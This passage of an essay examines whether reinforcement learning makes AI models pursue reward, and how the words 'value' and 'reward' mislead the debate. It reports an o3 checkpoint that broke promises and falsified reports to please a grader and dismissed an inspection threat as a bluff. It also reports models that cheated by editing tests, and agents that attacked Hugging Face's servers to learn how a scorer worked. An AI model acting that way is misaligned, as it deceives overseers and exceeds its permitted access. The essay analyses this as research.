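| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
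|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

The right-hand column is more informative for Turner's argument. The late checkpoint usually broke the promise before it read any documents, which might have reflected only a simple drive to finish tasks. But such a drive would not explain why it nearly always gave up the task when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. Some of the drop may come from the documents' heavy emphasis on honesty, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that this is why both rates for the early checkpoint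 fell below their starting levels.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the list-building task, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in another open model, Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned. In gpt-oss-120b at least, learning a particular way to cheat went along with a much broader tendency to satisfy graders.

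This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about reward, but the o3 results come from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and the extra training on documents could have changed the models in other ways. Part of the evidence could also be explained innocently, if a model uses the grading criteria as the best available guide to doing the task well, as a student who wants to write a good essay may use the marking scheme. The conflict with users and leadership makes this explanation less plausible for the late checkpoint, but a model could still treat graders as the best authority on what the task is.

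#### A number and a hint

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test. The model receives a request for one kind of number, odd or even, with a small hint beside it that the other kind earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the version of o3 that OpenAI released. It still sometimes followed the hint, though less reliably, when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it.

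To test whether the model was following the hint merely because it was conspicuous, the researchers labelled the same field as a cost or a loss. The model no longer followed it, which suggests that the label's meaning mattered. When they wrote the hint in an obscure, hard-to-read programming language, the late checkpoint still deciphered and followed it.

Threats of inspection had a limited effect. When the prompt stated that a person would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the instructions, the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint. In its written reasoning, it sometimes concluded that the threat was a bluff because there would be too many responses for anyone to read.

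### Reward as an end or as a means

Neither study can show whether a model seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a way to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both cases, since the two kinds of model act alike as long as a grader is present. They would behave differently later, when no grader is present or when pleasing it no longer helps protect the other goal.

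Commenters on the toy experiment argued over which kind o3 was. One thought the late checkpoint's behavior showed that it had no hidden long-term goal, because an AI with such a goal would not follow such a crude hint and reveal a fault that developers would then correct. The researcher who replied was not persuaded. Developers seldom do heavy retraining over a fault like this, the researcher argued, so the model might reasonably expect to lose nothing by revealing it. A model could also have begun seeking reward to serve a distant goal and then, after enough success, come to seek it without thinking about that goal. The researcher doubts that this checkpoint could pursue such a goal coherently over a long period, but thinks the test does not rule it out.

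Examining models' internal activity may eventually help, because their written reasoning is incomplete. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, a monitor of internal activity in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is causal evidence that the model was using what it knew about the grader. The policy in the REINFORCE example had no representation of a grader.

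The same ambiguity arises outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an evaluation attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. They might have wanted to know this because they wanted a high score or because they thought the score defined the task, and the finding doesn't settle which.

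### Turner's two forecasts

In December 2025 Turner made two forecasts that could prove him wrong. The first concerns a published demonstration of a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that meets three conditions. When clearly offered a choice between getting more reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without more reward, the system chooses more reward over 70% of the time across varied tasks. This preference came from ordinary training, without instructions or examples that taught the model to maximize reward. The system also tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

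The second forecast comes true only if the first already has and there is evidence that the behaviour didn't come from training on text about reward-seeking AIs. That evidence could be a replication in a model trained on no text about AI, or a credible analysis tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone. Turner predicts that no system will spontaneously become a reward optimizer.

The o3 study comes closest to satisfying the first forecast. Its late checkpoint had gone through ordinary training for capabilities, and it gave up the task about nine times in ten when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But the researchers tested that choice in only two situations that involved honesty, and keeping a promise is not a clear example of taking reward and leaving the task undone. The study does not meet the third condition, because the checkpoint adapted its behaviour to the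 grader and did not try to change or deceive it in these tests. None of the other experiments from 2024 to 2026 described here meets all three conditions either, so the first forecast remains unresolved, and therefore the second does too.

The third condition is also stricter than Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer, which required only that an agent reliably choose reward over the task. A model could meet Turner's definition by always doing whatever its grader preferred, at the expense of everything its developers wanted, but it would not count towards either forecast if it never tampered with the reward signal.

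## Confusions caused by the shared words value and reward

A learning signal doesn't settle what a trained system pursues, which is why researchers had to run experiments to find out. The words "value" and "reward" can hide this. In ordinary English, a person's values are what she cares about, and a reward is something she wants. An argument that relies on the word goes roughly like this:

1. A signal S changes the agent's behaviour during training.
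2. S is the agent's value (or reward).
3. Agents care about their values (or want their rewards).
4. So the agent cares about S, or about whatever its designers meant S to track.

"Value" means a learning signal in step 2 and a goal in step 3, so both steps can be true without supporting the conclusion. The two versions of the conclusion can also conflict. An agent that cares about S might tamper with whatever produces it, while an agent that cares about what S tracks would have no reason to.

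To repair the argument, we have to replace steps 2 and 3 with the factual claim that training this kind of agent with S produces an agent that steers towards S, or towards what S tracks. This claim needs evidence, which might be a formula, as with AIXI, a robot's wiring, or a test that separates the signal from its correlates. Designers who hope the agent will steer towards what S tracks also need evidence that S tracks what they have in mind.

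Using a word in two senses is a mistake only when someone draws a conclusion that would look unsupported if each sense had its own word.

### "Value" in neurorobotics

In an interview recorded in 2005 for Web of Stories, Edelman introduces value as something very important "philosophically speaking or morally speaking", and adds that he doesn't know how to put it. He then describes the locus coeruleus, a set of small blue spots with about 6,000 neurons each, which releases noradrenalin all over the brain as if through a leaky hose. Other structures release dopamine or acetylcholine. The moral language is odd here but seems harmless, because Edelman doesn't conclude that we can learn what is right from noradrenalin, or that anyone wants more of it.

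His next remark, that these systems give "rewards or punishments", is more likely to mislead. "Value" suggests a scale from bad to good, and Rohde and Di Paolo describe value systems as producing a "bipolar performance signal". That fits Darwin X, whose signal can be positive or negative, but not Darwin VII, whose value area responds to both good and bad tastes. A reader who relied on this description would wrongly expect Darwin VII's signal to drop after a bad taste. We can't tell whether the word caused the error or Rohde and Di Paolo were generalizing from other models.

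In a footnote, Rohde and Di Paolo also consider whether the dispute over value systems might be merely verbal, with "value" used for both a mechanism, such as neurons that modulate synapses, and a function, such as judging how well things are going. They think they can probably rule this out, because Edelman wrote that information about which stimuli will be "significant to the system" is built in. They take this to show that he literally reduced the function to the mechanism.

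The quotation is weak evidence for that, because "significant to the system" has the same ambiguity. It could mean that the stimuli will change the system's connections, which is true of all Edelman's robots, or that they will matter to it. But Rohde and Di Paolo are right that their criticism isn't about a word, since the semantic drift in their simulation would have happened whatever they had called the estimator.

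The alignment literature also uses the phrase "value system", but with a different meaning. In 2011 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, published a paper whose title begins "Complex Value Systems". His value systems are sets of preferences, not circuits that modulate synapses. A passage quoted in Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, cites his 2011 work to support the claim that human preferences are complex and fragile. A roboticist might find Yudkowsky's paper by accident, but would easily see that it covers a different subject.

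### Machines that want us to be happy

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard reasoned from a machine's learning signal to its goal. He argued that laws like Isaac Asimov's cannot make intelligent machines safe, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine would look for loopholes. He wanted machines to learn good behaviour instead. He wrote that learning needs values, "called emotions in humans", that reinforce behaviour positively or negatively. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would be reinforced positively when people were happy and negatively when they were unhappy.

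The values described so far are learning signals. But Hibbard also wrote that the machines "should want us to be happy and prosper", and he called this emotion love. That is a goal, and the column doesn't explain how the reinforcement would produce it. Without the word "values", the argument is that a signal which occurs when people are happy will shape the machine's behaviour, so the machine will want people to be happy. That reasoning fails for the maze network, which was rewarded for reaching the cheese but didn't always go for it.

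Hibbard had a theory that connected the two senses of "value", so it would be unfair to say that he was simply misled by the word. In an email to Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2002) distinguished goal-based planning from reinforcement learning and argued that the first emerges from the second. He reasoned that a learner needs a model of the world to work out which behaviour led to a delayed reward, and that this model then allows it to plan. The following May, Hibbard (2003) defined an AI as an information process that "has some values that it tries to satisfy" by means of reinforcement learning and a world model.

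That definition makes values goals by stipulation, just as reward is AIXI's goal. But that reinforcement learning leads to such an agent is a factual claim, and Hibbard's argument for it is too weak. REINFORCE assigns credit without a world model, and an agent that learned to plan might plan for something that only accompanied the signal in training.

Durant Schoon, who took part in the same email discussion, noticed the double meaning. Schoon (2003) regarded happiness as a signal that someone has achieved a goal, rather than as a goal in itself. Hibbard (2003) replied that happiness is the signal in human brains, while for the AI's brain, observing that signal is the value. This clarifies what happiness is for people, but not whether observing it is what trains the AI or what the AI aims at.

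#### From milk to love

Hibbard expected an AI's simple values to grow into richer ones. A baby starts by valuing its mother's touch, warmth and milk, and comes to love her. In the same way, he thought, an AI that started by valuing smiles would build a model of what makes people happy in the long term. Yudkowsky objected that an AI that valued expressions of happiness could satisfy that value by drugging people or by making quintillions of tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that his model of the world had never led him to think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

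This is a good description of people, but it helps Hibbard's case only if the AI would change the way people do. A grown child still loves its mother long after it stops needing her milk, so the love has become a goal of its own. But when Schoon asked why an AI's values would become richer, Hibbard said that the process was the same as creating subgoals. An agent pursues a subgoal only as a means to something else, and gives it up when it finds an easier way to get what it wants. If the AI cared about families and friendships only because they produced smiles, it would have no objection to replacing them with mannequins that smiled more reliably.

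Here the word "values" seems to have made a weak inference more persuasive. It covered both what a creature loves for its own sake and what it uses as a means, so the comparison with a baby looked closer than it was.

#### Whose values?

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a response to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), Hibbard (2003) warned that companies and governments would choose the "reinforcement learning values" of the largest AIs to match their own values, such as profit or military power. He therefore wanted a democratic movement to regulate what AIs value. Yudkowsky (2003), then at SIAI, thought these companies and governments were more likely to destroy the world by accident. He predicted that their AI "would not hear what they thought they had said".

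Their political disagreement thus depended partly on the claim that training reliably gives an AI the goal its designers reinforce, and that claim needs evidence. If it is true, it matters a great deal who chooses the training signal. If it is false, an elected government could choose an admirable signal and still get an AI that pursues something else.

### Yudkowsky's two objections

Yudkowsky objected to two different parts of Hibbard's proposal. The earlier objection concerned the step from signal to goal. Yudkowsky (2002) imagined a system in which reinforcement changes the patterns it uses to judge possible futures. Once the system can modify itself, it judges every plan by its current goals, including the plan of deleting its reinforcement modules. Keeping the modules may change its goals, and it would then do less to achieve its current ones. So it deletes the modules, and its goals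 stop changing.

Twenty years later, Turner used similar reasoning about an AI that leaves its reward button alone. The argument works when reinforcement changes what a system aims at. In Hibbard's design, however, the values stay fixed and reinforcement teaches the AI how to satisfy them. Deleting the reinforcement would make such an AI worse at satisfying its values, so it would have a reason to keep the reinforcement. Hibbard and Yudkowsky used "reinforcement" for two different processes, which may be why each thought the other had missed the point.

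The later objection was that the signal might not track happiness. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence could easily tell such pictures from people. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the AI doesn't look over its code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." The AI could know what its designers meant and still act on whatever the recognizer counted as a smile.

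Yudkowsky later explained in *Magical Categories* why training examples wouldn't prevent this. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms, and the number of ways to sort those forms into smiles and everything else is 2 raised to that number. For a smaller example, an image of four pixels can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them. If a trainer labels ten of the images, 2⁶ = 64 of these ways still agree with every label. Which one the machine learns depends on its built-in tendencies, which may not match what the trainer had in mind.

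Yudkowsky blamed Hibbard's mistake on people's tendency to underestimate how complicated their own concepts are and to expect a machine to find stupid whatever they find stupid. He didn't blame the word "values", and his objection doesn't depend on Hibbard having used it.

But this objection assumes the step that his earlier one had questioned. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that a vast number of tiny smiley faces would outweigh people's frantic frowns. In *Magical Categories*, he added that even an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Both predictions assume that the AI acts to raise the recognizer's output. An expected utility maximizer, a program that chooses whichever action has the highest expected score, does act this way, but it would still have to be shown that an agent trained by reinforcement does too.

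In 2001, Hibbard concluded that the machine would want what the signal was meant to track. He eventually withdrew his proposal because he decided that the machine would pursue the signal instead, not because of the smiley faces. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he writes that the AI "will maximize its reinforcement" by modifying people so that they are easier to satisfy. He cites Hutter, whose ideal agent maximizes its reward by definition, but neither of Hibbard's texts gives evidence that a machine trained the way he proposed would become such an agent.

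### Sentences about maximizing reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner quotes standard works on reinforcement learning that describe agents as maximizing reward. A well-known survey, for example, describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximizes "some long-run measure of reinforcement". This correctly describes the algorithm's purpose, and it misleads only readers who take it as a prediction about a trained agent.

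Some readers have made that mistake. Olli Järviniemi wrote in a review of the essay that "definitely some people do" reason this way, and added, "I did." Järviniemi also found that "maximizing reward" could mean several different things, and that taking the phrase for granted had been confusing. Turner admits making the same mistake. These admissions are the clearest evidence that the vocabulary has misled anyone.

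Bengio's talk, which Turner treats as a prominent example, is a less clear case. Turner says the next slide cited a paper arguing that advanced agents will intervene in the provision of their reward. If so, that paper's arguments may have persuaded Bengio, rather than the word "reward".

An OpenAI paper gives another doubtful illustration of reward hacking, the term for both gaming a task and tampering with reward. In 1902, the government of Hanoi paid citizens for each rat tail they handed in, and people responded by farming rats. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, objected that these people already wanted money, whereas an AI doesn't start out wanting reward and is merely updated by it. Calling both the payment and the update "reward" makes them sound like the same thing.

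He is right about the comparison, but the paper's conclusion may still hold. OpenAI's researchers argued that making models more intelligent is unlikely to stop them from exploiting faulty rewards. That could be true even of models with no desire for reward, because a more capable model will come across more exploits and training will strengthen the ones that score well.

### Would other words help?

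Järviniemi found "cognition-updater", Turner's replacement for "reward", helpful. But the new name also implies a theory of what reward does, and a name that describes a mechanism can turn out to be wrong. This happened with a longer term that remains in one sentence of Turner's essay, "antecedent-computation-reinforcer". It implies that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, which Turner later said was incorrect as a general description of policy gradients. He has also said that he got carried away with in-group terminology, and that this limited the essay's reach.

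"Reinforcement" is more familiar, but it doesn't prevent the inference. The survey that Turner criticizes uses the word, and so does Hibbard's 2012 prediction. "Motives" is clearer because it can only mean goals. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) uses it in claiming that we can design the motives of intelligent machines. The change of word made the claim easier to see but no better supported.

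Ngo's proposal to speak separately of the algorithm's target and the policy's target is more useful because people then have to say what each one is. Read this way, the survey's sentence specifies only the algorithm's target. Anyone who believes the two targets are the same has to say so, and others can ask why.

The distinction doesn't fit every system. Darwin VII's learning rule has no target in this sense, because nothing in it works to increase the signal. AIXI has no trained policy separate from the formula that chooses its actions. In these cases it is enough to describe separately the signal and what the system steers towards.

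### Are experts really misled?

Turner writes in a footnote to his 2022 essay that he has met several alignment researchers who had already absorbed its main point. Ngo compared the textbook sentences to the way biologists talk about evolution. Biologists can say that evolution optimizes for genetic fitness without believing that animals want fitness. Ngo also defended *Reward is Enough*, a paper that proposes reward maximization as a route to general intelligence. Turner had criticized the paper and later accepted that he had misunderstood part of it, so suspicion of the word "reward" can also lead to misreading.

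Turner still thinks the mistake is common. In his experience, people who accept the point in general go on to make arguments that ignore it, then deny believing the mistaken version when challenged. That may well happen, but he would see the same thing if their reasoning were sound and only their wording were careless. The readers who admitted to the mistake were volunteers on a forum, so their admissions don't show how many experts share it.

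Most of the disagreements would also have remained if the terms had been different. Hibbard and Yudkowsky would still have disagreed about whether a recognizer trained on smiles would count molecular pictures of smiles as smiles, and about whether a self-modifying AI would keep its reinforcement. With better terms, they would have seen sooner which of these questions they were arguing about.

Järviniemi's experience suggests that the correction can also mislead. Järviniemi retracted the review for a time, partly out of deference to people who disagreed with Turner, and then restored it with a clarification. Readers could too easily have concluded that AI systems are unlikely to seek reward, which Järviniemi doesn't believe.
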